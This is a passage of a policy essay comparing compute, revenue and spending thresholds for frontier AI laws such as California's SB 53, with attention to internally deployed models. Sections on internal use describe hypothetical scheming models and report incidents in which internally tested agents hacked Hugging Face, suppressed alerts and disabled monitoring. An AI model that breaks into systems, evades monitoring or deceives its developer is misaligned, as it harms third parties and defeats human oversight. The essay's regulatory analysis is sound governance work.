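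A rolling look-back would shorten the delay. If California counted revenue over any 12 consecutive months, Anthropic would probably have counted as large by the end of March 2025, nine months earlier than under the calendar-year test, and certainly by the end of June. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals delay a fast-growing company's entry only slightly, because the latest year makes up most of the total. Anthropic booked $5.01 billion from 2023 through 2025, just enough to pass the bill's $5 billion revenue test for its top tier, and 91 percent of that came in 2025.

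Lawmakers could get an even earlier warning from run rates, but one unusually good month can make a small company look large. A company that earned $45 million in December and $10 million in every other month would have a December run rate of $540 million on annual revenue of $155 million. Lawmakers might reasonably use run rates to decide which companies must notify the regulator, but run rates are too unstable for deciding which companies must hire auditors.

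As the industry grows, more and more companies will pass a fixed spending threshold, even if the law indexes it or uses a rolling look-back. A relative threshold would prevent this. For example, the law could cover the five companies that spend the most on AI research, or every company that spends at least 10 percent as much as the largest spender. If OpenAI were the largest spender, the second rule would have raised the threshold from $781 million based on 2024 spending to $1.92 billion based on 2025 spending, without an amendment.

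But a company can't tell whether it is covered without knowing what its rivals spend, and most of them keep that private. The regulator would have to collect figures from every plausible candidate, including companies that turned out not to be covered. With a fixed limit of five companies, the fifth-largest spender could lose its duties because a rival overtook it, even though its own systems were as dangerous as before. If ten companies could build systems capable of catastrophic harm, there would be no good reason to regulate only five.

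A threshold set as a percentage of the largest budget doesn't limit coverage to a fixed number of companies, and the regulator could solve much of the information problem by publishing a dollar figure every January based on the previous year's filings. But the threshold would still rise whenever the largest budget grew. A company spending $1.5 billion a year would have been covered by the 2024 figure and exempt under the 2025 one without becoming any safer.

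Letting an agency change the threshold is the most flexible option. The agency could respond to evidence about risk as well as spending, and could lower the amount if developers that spend less started to matter. It would need the authority to do so, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't give it, and California's department can only give advice. An agency might also act slowly or be too influenced by the companies it regulates. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if compute were becoming a worse guide to capability, even a very competent regulator couldn't fix a compute threshold by updating it. Updating a spending threshold is easier, because spending still identifies the leading companies and the agency mainly has to choose an amount.

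The best arrangement is probably a fixed dollar threshold that an agency can raise or lower within limits set by the legislature. The threshold would apply to spending over any 12 months as well as spending planned for the current year. Companies could tell whether they were covered, and the agency could consult the relative figures without having to base coverage on them automatically. Based on the back-test, a $1 billion threshold would have kept covering the record-setting companies from 2024 to 2026 without any change, although an agency might have wanted to raise it to avoid covering too many others.

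### Why adding a revenue test doesn't repair the compute test

Most of these advantages disappear when a law covers only companies that meet both a compute threshold and a size threshold, as SB 53's upper tier does. A company below 10^26 operations stays outside that tier however much it earns, so the revenue threshold can only narrow the group of companies that meet the compute threshold.

The table compares what happens to each kind of trigger as the industry changes. "Spending alone" means Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test, which also counts planned spending.

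| Change | Compute alone | Spending alone | Compute *and* revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new developer reaches the frontier with 5×10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered, if it spends enough | Not covered |
| A run of 10^26 operations becomes cheap | Covers startups | Still excludes startups | Still excludes startups with little revenue |
| A developer's revenue grows tenfold in a year | No effect | No effect | May cover it up to a year late |
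| AI revenue and budgets grow across the industry | Covers more developers | Covers more developers | Covers more developers |

The combined trigger avoids covering too many small developers. As training runs of 10^26 operations become routine, the revenue test will increasingly determine which developers are in the upper tier. But the combined trigger still misses developers who train capable models with less compute, and it also leaves out other developers until their revenue has grown enough. Anthropic in 2024 illustrates both problems. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 2.7×10^25 operations, about a quarter of the compute threshold, and Anthropic's revenue was also far below the revenue threshold.

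For established companies, the weakness is less serious than it looks. SB 53 still covers OpenAI because of GPT-4.5, whatever the company trains next.

A newcomer has no such history. Suppose a laboratory founded in 2027 earns $3 billion in 2028, spends $2 billion on research and takes the lead in 2029 with a model trained with 5×10^25 operations. A trigger of $1 billion in research spending would cover it, but SB 53 would not. The best defense of California's approach is that new leaders are rare. Since GPT-4, only Anthropic in 2024 and Google in 2025 have joined OpenAI at the top of Epoch's index. But regulators are also likely to know less about a newcomer than about any other developer.

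## Does a company trigger reach AI that is used only inside the company?

A company trigger can cover AI used only inside the company, but only if the law's duties begin before public release. The same is true of a compute trigger. The choice between them matters mainly for companies that do ambitious work without training a model above the compute threshold, and for regulators trying to learn who has a powerful unreleased model.

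Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Safety rules often begin at release, because a release is easy to see and customers may then depend on the product. But a developer can use a new model for months before releasing it, or never release it because it is too dangerous to sell or gives the company an advantage over its rivals. A rule that begins at release does not cover this internal use.

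### How much research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

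Both companies measured their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Such figures are hard to compare even within one company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90 percent of the company's code. Anthropic later put Claude's share of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared files) at more than 80 percent in May 2026. Claude's share had probably not fallen, so the two figures likely measure different things.

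The version of a model that staff use can also be riskier than the one customers get. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which a public chatbot normally can't do. Internal use also shapes what the company releases later, so outsiders have reason to care about it even if every released model is safe.

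### What could go wrong before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, examined these risks for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps only internally. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a company that automated their work could pull further ahead of its rivals, and might then prefer not to sell access to the system it used.

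They describe two main dangers. One is that a developer unknowingly gives research work to a "scheming" model, which covertly pursues goals the developer did not intend. The model could gain access to more resources as it helped build its successors, and the company might even have put it in charge of safety research. The other is that AI speeds up one company's research so much that it gains enormous power before governments notice, which could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

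The paper addresses its five remedies to companies rather than legislatures. Five months later, California passed SB 53, which contains weaker versions of several of them.

| Remedy proposed by Stix and colleagues | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Test for scheming before internal use, and apply safeguards | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use. The law requires no particular test. |
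| Limit who may use the most capable systems, and for what | Explain how the company protects unreleased weights. The law sets no limits on use. |
| Create a board and a separate team to oversee internal use | Explain internal governance, in whatever form the company chooses. |
| Share capabilities, test results and safety measures with selected staff and agencies | Send the state summaries of risk assessments. |
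| Prepare emergency plans with governments | Explain how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents. |

The dangers Stix and colleagues described were hypothetical at the time, and they acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used AI internally. There is now some evidence that AI can cause serious harm before its release. CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two models involved was not publicly available.

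A law that applied only after a model's release would not have covered that model. The incident doesn't show scheming in the sense Stix and colleagues meant, though a later disclosure comes somewhat closer. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the state's account of an October report in which OpenAI said that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. There is no comparable evidence for the second danger, a secret accumulation of power.

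### What SB 53 requires for internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer therefore has to publish the required report on each new frontier model only when somebody outside the company gets access. Separate provisions cover internal use, and most of them bind only large frontier developers.

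A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally." It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must follow its framework, but it chooses the methods itself.

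The law doesn't define "extensively." Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long a company uses a model, how widely, or how much it relies on the results. Suppose 20 researchers use a new model for six weeks, and it writes most of the code for the company's next training run. Few people used the model, but it had a large effect on the company's work, so the company could reasonably argue either way about whether it should have reviewed the risks first.

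Large developers send the state summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months, but don't have to include the test results or logs behind them. Ziosi and her co-authors call California's approach "trust but verify" and say it lets government bodies check companies' claims, whereas Kwon and Casper find no way to verify the summaries. Kwon and Casper's reading fits the text of SB 53 better, because the law gives the office that receives the summaries no power to demand the evidence, although the Attorney General can sue a large developer over a misleading statement.

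The 15-day rule for reporting critical safety incidents binds every frontier developer, and the state's form must ask whether an incident was associated with internal use. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
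- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that broke into 100 companies and did $5 million of damage to each would reach half the damage threshold. Its developer would not have to report this unless somebody was hurt or the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

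According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, California legislators narrowed their bill's duty to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. New York's bill at the time required a report even when there was only a potential for serious harm.

### What is known about compliance in 2026

The July incident was an early test of the reporting rule, and the state concluded the rule didn't apply. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Public accounts describe no deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, which rules out three of the four categories.

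The deception category is less clear. Mission Local says the reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing something else. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. The official also spoke before outside investigators published their findings later that month.

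Those investigators had access only because OpenAI allowed it. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to a period of 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. SB 53 did not provide for an independent audit that the state could have used instead.

There is even less public evidence about the summaries of internal-use risk. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where companies can submit them but gives no count of filings. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A large developer on the default schedule would have owed three summaries by early October, but the public can't tell whether any company sent one. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee,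 said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

The state's first annual incident report, due at the start of 2027, may help a little. It will contain anonymized totals, so it won't identify companies that failed to report, and it doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries.

Another weakness of the reporting deadline is that it begins only when the developer discovers the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company with poor monitoring could meet the deadline and still leave the state uninformed for months.

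California is pursuing the case under much older laws. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the start of October, and the state sued on November 16. The complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public nuisance laws, which have no compute or revenue thresholds. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

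If the figure is right, the public learned it from a lawsuit rather than from anything published under SB 53. General laws can therefore reach internal testing without a special trigger, but such lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, so they can't replace a duty to assess the danger beforehand.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked that the law require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity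 throughout development, to stop models from circumventing a company's own controls.

A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a duty to monitor would fix part of the discovery problem. The duty would also cover break-ins that cause far less than $1 billion in damage. But the quoted proposal doesn't mention reporting those break-ins to the state, and requiring that would mean changing the definition of a critical safety incident. The duty also focuses on harm to third parties. A model that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research might compromise nobody else's information, so a company could monitor for everything on OpenAI's list and still miss the sabotage.

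OpenAI didn't specify in the quoted passage whether the duty would bind every frontier developer or only large ones. The choice would matter to a startup. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's own tighter security took considerable engineering work and computing power, and delayed its research.

The proposal would apply to "frontier models," so it appears to keep the compute trigger and change only the duties. For a company that SB 53 already covers, changing the duties is enough to extend the law to models in training.

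### The duties matter more than the trigger

A model-based trigger can reach a model before release, as SB 1047 shows, because the bill's duties would have begun before training. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. That is plausible, though Wiener wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time. Nobody can know whether the bill's safety protocol would have prevented the attack.

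Other laws and bills with compute triggers differ widely in how they treat unreleased models. The entries on the European Union and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, draw on Kwon and Casper's analysis.

| Law or bill | Trigger | What applies before release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute and training cost | Safety protocol and means of shutdown before training |
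| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Compute | Developers must hand over code, data and weights on request, but the ban on noncompliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Compute or official designation | Probably covers internal use, but detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | Compute, plus revenue for most internal-use duties | Framework, summaries and incident reports |
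| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Compute, plus revenue and spending for the upper tiers | Summaries from large developers, and a federal power to suspend internal use by any frontier developer |

The differences come from how the drafters defined deployment and when each duty begins, so a company trigger would not remove them. For example, a law might require every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to publish a safety report before releasing a model. That law would cover the leading laboratories, but it would not require a report on a model that one of them used internally for two years and never released.

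Ball's argument that rules for the company could cover unreleased models is therefore an argument about duties, which can follow either kind of trigger.

### What a company trigger adds

A company trigger does help with a developer whose models each stay below the compute threshold. Suppose a laboratory trains 40 models with 5×10^25 operations each and has them work together on its research. Training them takes 2×10^27 operations in total, 20 times the threshold, but SB 53 doesn't apply because none of the models is a frontier model. A trigger based on research spending could cover the laboratory, and company-wide duties could then require it to assess the models as a group.

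If the same laboratory had once trained a frontier model, broader duties would be enough to cover its small models. SB 53's whistleblower provisions already work this way, since they cover catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever their size. A safety employee could report a danger from the small models to the Attorney General, but the company would not have to include that danger in its summaries to the state.

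It is uncertain how much this gap matters. Stix and colleagues focus on the most advanced systems because small, specialized ones are usually less likely to pose severe risks. They mention models that monitor other models as an exception. If a small monitor fails, a much more capable system may act unobserved.

A training run that has not yet reached the threshold is another difficult case. Suppose a developer begins a 100-day run that will use 2×10^26 operations at a steady rate. SB 53 covers the developer from the first day, but the model doesn't pass 10^26 until day 50. Researchers may be testing a saved copy on programming tasks by day 30.

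The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the day-30 copy might not count, and the duties for frontier models might not apply to it. The definition of a frontier developer supports counting it, because it refers to a frontier model for which the developer "intends to use" enough compute. The legislature could resolve this by adding models in training to the first definition. A company trigger would also cover a developer that had always planned to stop its run at 9×10^25 operations.

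A company trigger may be most useful for finding the companies. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know what a company has trained to tell whether the law applies, but may have no power to ask until it knows that the law applies. If a model is used only internally, the regulator may have none of the clues that a release would provide. New York will require large frontier developers to register, which helps, but a developer must first recognize that it is covered, and registration doesn't reveal which systems it runs internally.

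Research spending is harder to hide than a model. A company that spends $2 billion a year has to raise or earn the money, hire people, and buy chips or rent computing power, all of which leave records. Those records would give a regulator a reason to ask questions even if the company had never released anything. Cloud providers' records could similarly support a compute trigger, but a regulator would have no cloud provider to ask about a developer that owns its chips.

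A revenue trigger doesn't offer this advantage, because a laboratory that uses its AI only internally may sell almost nothing. Under SB 53, it would then stay in the basic tier and would not have to give the state a framework or summaries of internal-use risk, however powerful its model.

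## Which capable developers does a revenue threshold miss?

A revenue threshold misses laboratories that have raised billions of dollars but sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which has $7 billion in funding and no product, is probably the clearest current example. Other developers can also stay out of the states' upper tier, though only partly because of revenue. Some build strong models with too little compute to qualify and let anyone download them, and some projects belong to universities, charities or governments.

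| Kind of developer | Example | What keeps it out of the upper tier | Would a spending test cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded laboratory without sales | Safe Superintelligence | Revenue, and possibly compute | Yes, if it spends fast enough |
| Developer of efficient open-weight models | DeepSeek | Compute, whatever its revenue | Only if spending alone is enough |
| Public or nonprofit project | A university using a state computing cluster | Possibly its legal status | Only if the law covers public bodies |

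### Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to build AI more capable than humans. Two years later, it had released no product and given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). It had raised more than $3 billion before the chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion.

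SSI can easily afford to cross the compute threshold. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or 1 percent of what SSI has raised. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the company expects Nvidia's money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. California's SB 53 applies to SSI only if it has already started a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, which would put it in the law's basic tier.

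Globes reported that the company might soon unveil its first product. Even if sales began in late 2026, they would be very unlikely to reach $500 million by the end of December, so the company would stay out of the upper tier throughout 2027.

SB 53 counts an investor's revenue only if the investor controls the laboratory. Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have both invested in Safe Superintelligence, and each has sales far above the $500 million threshold. But a minority stake doesn't normally give control. At Safe Superintelligence's April 2025 valuation of $32 billion, even a $5 billion investment would buy less than a sixth of the shares.

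California's statute doesn't specify how much influence amounts to control. Ball's draft statute sets the line at 25 percent of voting interests, the right to appoint most of the board, or some other controlling influence. A number like this would help a laboratory work out in advance whether a new investor would change its status.

Exame reports that Nvidia agreed to the deal only after getting rare access to the laboratory's secret research. California has no comparable access, so an investor may know far more about the risks of that research than the officials responsible for public safety.

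Exame reports that Sutskever thinks progress now depends more on new ideas than on using more chips and data. If he is right, his company could build something very capable without crossing the 10^26 compute threshold, and neither of California's tests, revenue or compute, would cover it.

The Insider places Safe Superintelligence among the "neolabs," new companies pursuing research directions that they think OpenAI and Anthropic have missed. Whether others, such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, fall into the same gap depends on their revenue last year and the size of their largest training run, neither of which private companies have to publish.

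### Open-weight models below the compute line

Removing the revenue test wouldn't bring DeepSeek under SB 53, based on the available estimates. Both R1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were trained with less than a tenth of the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

SB 53 can apply to DeepSeek even though the company is in China, because the law covers any "person" who trains a frontier model. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, since others can then use, copy and modify it. If a future DeepSeek model exceeded 10^26 operations in training, California would require a basic report from the company. That requirement would be hard to enforce, because a court order is of little use against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

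Open weights also allow a model to cross the computing threshold without any developer crossing it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25. The finished model took 1.1×10^26 operations, so it arguably counts as a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use," and neither company has used enough.

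*More on SB 53* similarly concludes that companies that customize someone else's model have no duties under the law. That makes sense for a hospital making small changes, but less sense for a company that spends heavily to make an open model much more capable.

### Why a phone maker might count

Revenue can also put two developers of equally capable models in different tiers. In September 2026, a model from Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, led the rankings of open-weight models. If that model took more than 10^26 operations to train, Xiaomi's phone sales make the company a large frontier developer, even if it has earned nothing from AI. Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that specialize in AI, would have to earn $500 million, mostly from AI, to be in the same tier.

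Suppose the phone maker Xiaomi and an AI specialist with $200 million in revenue each release a model that was trained with 2×10^26 operations and that anyone can download. Xiaomi has the heavier duties and can be fined, while the specialist has only the basic duties. But the danger from a copy of either model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

Many other large companies could start developing AI models, as Xiaomi did. *More on SB 53* cites an industry count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and manufacturers. Any of them would enter California's upper tier by starting one large enough training run. The critique predicts that nearly all of them will license a model instead because it is cheaper, so the compute test should keep most of them out of that tier.

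### Universities, charities and governments

SB 53 doesn't exempt nonprofits or define "gross revenues." Nonprofits usually record donations and grants as revenue, but companies don't record money from selling their own shares as revenue. A charity that received $600 million in grants for AI research could therefore count as large the following year. A startup that raised the same amount from investors would not, although it had just as much to spend on that research.

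It's unclear whether SB 53 applies to public developers at all. The law calls for a plan, due by January 1, 2027, for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, if the legislature provides the money. The cluster would go to the University of California if possible. A university team that used it to train a model with more than 10^26 operations might appear to be a large frontier developer, since the university takes in far more than $500 million a year. But a developer must be a "person," a word the law's AI chapter doesn't define, and a court might hesitate to apply it to a state institution. New York avoided some of this uncertainty by exempting Empire AI, its own research computing consortium.

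SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company could therefore have fewer duties for a model it built for a federal agency than for a similar commercial one. Changing the revenue threshold wouldn't affect either exception.

### How much do the gaps matter?

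If a revenue threshold misses open-weight developers, the danger depends partly on how far behind they are. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about eight months to match GPT-5.

If the aim is to learn about new dangers as early as possible, covering the leading developers usually achieves most of it, because others lag four to eight months behind. Suppose a leading developer releases a model in January and discloses that it can help with a serious cyberattack. By Epoch's estimate, anyone might be able to download a comparable model in May. Companies could use the months in between to fix vulnerable software.

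But most legislation takes longer than four months. If officials wait for evidence from the leading companies before drafting rules for open models, those models will probably catch up before the rules apply.

An average lag can also be misleading about a particular danger. Epoch's index combines many tests, so an open model that is months behind overall could still match the leaders at hacking or biology, or be even further behind on those skills.

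We can't measure the gap a revenue threshold leaves by missing Safe Superintelligence in a comparable way, because the company has released nothing and so has no public test scores. It could be well ahead of OpenAI or well behind it. That uncertainty is a good reason to want some information from the company, but it is weak evidence that the company is dangerous.

### A laboratory with $3 billion and no revenue

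Suppose a laboratory called Hazel has raised $3 billion from investors and trained one model with 2×10^26 operations. It uses the model only for its own research, has no customers and belongs to no larger group of companies.

Hazel is a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one.

| SB 53 requirement | What it means for Hazel |
|---|---|
| Basic report on each new frontier model | Nothing is due until Hazel makes the model available to a third party. Access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. |
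| Critical safety incident reports | Applies |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies, but Hazel can stay silent |
| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Applies, and employees can sue |
| Published framework, reviewed every year | Doesn't apply |
| Risk assessments in model reports | Doesn't apply |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Doesn't apply |
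| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Doesn't apply |
| The act's civil penalties | Don't apply |

Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, correctly says that developers must publish basic information about their models even before they have any revenue. But that duty does not apply to Hazel as long as it does not release its model. Tran also says that frontier developers in general must publish a safety framework, but the statute requires this only of large ones.

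The whistleblower rule covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at Hazel who happened to notice a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If Hazel employed nobody to work on those risks, the new protection might cover none of its staff.

Tran argues that the revenue threshold puts the heaviest burdens on the most powerful and potentially riskiest companies. Hazel is an exception because it could have one of the world's most capable models while California received no routine information about it.

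### Hazel under a spending test

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause is based on annual spending, past or planned, so $3 billion in the bank isn't enough to trigger it. Whether the clause covers Hazel depends on how quickly Hazel spends the money.

This table assumes that Hazel starts spending in January, spends at a steady rate and puts all the money into AI research.

| Time taken to spend $3 billion | Spending per year | Ball and Ramakrishnan's test | FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test |
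|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $1.5 billion | Covered from January of the first year | Passed after 8 months |
| Three years | $1 billion | Not covered, because spending must exceed $1 billion | Passed after 12 months |
| Four years | $750 million | Not covered | Passed after 16 months |

The sample clause works well for a laboratory that spends quickly to reach the frontier, but less well for one that spends more slowly. A 36-month spending total covers both, because the slower laboratory's spending adds up over that period.

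A developer could dispute whether computing power it receives in exchange for shares counts as spending. Exame reports that Nvidia is contributing money and, above all, processing power to Safe Superintelligence. If Hazel received $800 million of computing for shares and spent $400 million in cash, it could argue that it had spent only $400 million. Ball's draft statute might prevent this by counting expenditures recognized under standard American accounting rules, which generally require a company to record services it pays for in shares.

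The FRONTIER Act has a spending test, but its $50 million revenue test would keep Hazel in the basic tier even if Hazel spent the full $3 billion.

Hazel would still face stronger rules than in California. It would owe daily fines for violations, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its model in an emergency, and it would have to report more incidents. Under the bill, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model are critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. If a foreign state stole Hazel's weights, Hazel would have to tell the federal government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the theft had happened. SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury.

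Hazel has one possible argument that the bill doesn't cover it. The bill defines a foundation model as one that somebody makes available or uses "in interstate or foreign commerce," and Hazel might argue that private research isn't commerce. This would probably fail, because American courts interpret interstate commerce broadly and the bill expressly addresses internal use. Still, the drafters could settle the point by adding internal research to the definition.

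Interest on Hazel's savings might put it in the upper tier even if it had no customers. If Hazel spent $1.5 billion steadily over its first year and earned 4 percent on the remaining cash, it would receive about $90 million in interest. The bill doesn't define "gross revenues." An accountant would normally list the interest as other income rather than sales, but tax rules often include interest in gross receipts, and under that broader definition Hazel would pass both tests.

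It would be odd for a laboratory's safety duties to depend on the interest rate. Removing the $50 million test would avoid the question.

### Does the spread of dangerous AI defeat company triggers?

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the broader possibility that dangerous abilities spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. A law covering only the largest developers would then miss much of the danger.

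They reply that the leaders would still need special attention. The most advanced systems might pose new risks, such as sophisticated deception during training, or make familiar ones worse. For example, an AI agent that could do more of the work on a biological weapon by itself would be more worrying than a chatbot that only answered questions. Society would still need to learn about those risks from the companies that encounter them first.

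Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" for the models behind the frontier. A second set of company-level rules might work if only a manageable number of companies were building the dangerous ones, but they doubt the number would stay that low for long. Governments could strictly limit who may possess or use powerful models. That would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little unless other countries cooperated.

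They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against misuse of AI, which would probably involve using frontier models for defense. This seems right, because better defenses help no matter who built the attacker's model. A trigger only selects which developers have duties, so it can't do much about copies of a model already on thousands of computers.

The reply is partly convincing. A law that covers the leaders can be worthwhile even if it doesn't solve everything, and lowering a threshold wouldn't solve the problem of open models spreading either. But the reply doesn't justify leaving out a leading laboratory because it has no revenue. If Hazel is at the frontier, it is one of the companies whose risks Ball and Ramakrishnan most want to understand. Their argument therefore supports covering Hazel, and their spending test would do so if it spent more than $1 billion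 a year.

California can fix this gap more easily than it can deal with open-weight models. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the Department of Technology to consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer applies to "well-resourced" frontier developers. A laboratory with $3 billion is plainly well-resourced. In its first review, due by January 1, 2027, the department could recommend counting a frontier developer as large if it has either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

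That would cover Hazel at the two-year pace in the table. To cover it at the slower rates as well, the department could recommend measuring spending over 36 months, as the FRONTIER Act does.

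## Can a company arrange its affairs to stay outside the rules?

A company can't escape SB 53's revenue threshold just by splitting itself up, because the law adds together the revenue of companies under common control. It has a better chance of avoiding the rules in other ways, because the law doesn't define control, doesn't clearly add together the computing power that related companies use, and has no rule for a company that buys a finished model.

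Suppose a law covers every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and a founder plans to spend $2.4 billion. She could divide the work among three companies that spend $800 million each. She could put the laboratory in a separate company owned by a dozen investors, none of whom controls it. She could hire a contractor to train the model, or postpone some payments until January.

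Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the first of these and reply that other fields of law have long had ways to look past such arrangements. Their own sample clause includes no such method, because it counts what a single "individual or entity" spends and never mentions affiliates.

### How other laws look past a corporate structure

The usual remedy is an affiliate definition, which combines the figures of companies that control one another or have the same controller. Under such a definition, the founder's three companies would again total $2.4 billion. Whether companies are combined then depends on what counts as control.

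Banking law addresses this problem with a detailed definition of control. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25 percent of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of most directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence over management or policies. The first two tests are fairly easy to apply. The third covers an investor who holds only 24 percent of the voting shares but still directs the bank. The Federal Reserve's rules also presume control when an investor holds a third of the total equity, even if most of those shares carry no votes. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) uses nearly the same three tests but leaves out the presumption about equity.

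Labor law depends more on how businesses operate. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 1965 Supreme Court case about a small radio station in Mobile, Alabama, and a labor board's revenue threshold. The Court accepted the board's practice of treating nominally separate businesses as one "integrated enterprise" and counting their revenue together. The criteria are interrelated operations, common management, centralized control of labor relations, and common ownership. A version for AI might include shared researchers, code and chips, which would help cover two laboratories that work as one but have different owners on paper.

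Piercing the corporate veil means holding owners responsible for their company's debts. The details vary by state, but courts generally ask whether the owners ignored the company's separate existence, for example by mixing its money with their own, and whether respecting that separateness would lead to fraud or injustice. Courts use it as a last resort, usually after somebody has been harmed.

The cases Ball and Ramakrishnan cite here are less reassuring than their argument. In one, from New York in 1966, a man had allegedly divided a taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs carrying the minimum insurance. An injured pedestrian sued him personally, and the court found the complaint insufficient. In a 2005 bankruptcy case, cited for a related doctrine, the appeals court refused to combine the debts of a corporate group. Courts can disregard a corporate structure, but they are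 reluctant to do so unless the legislature tells them to, so an AI law should say which companies to count together.

### Applying SB 53 to real companies

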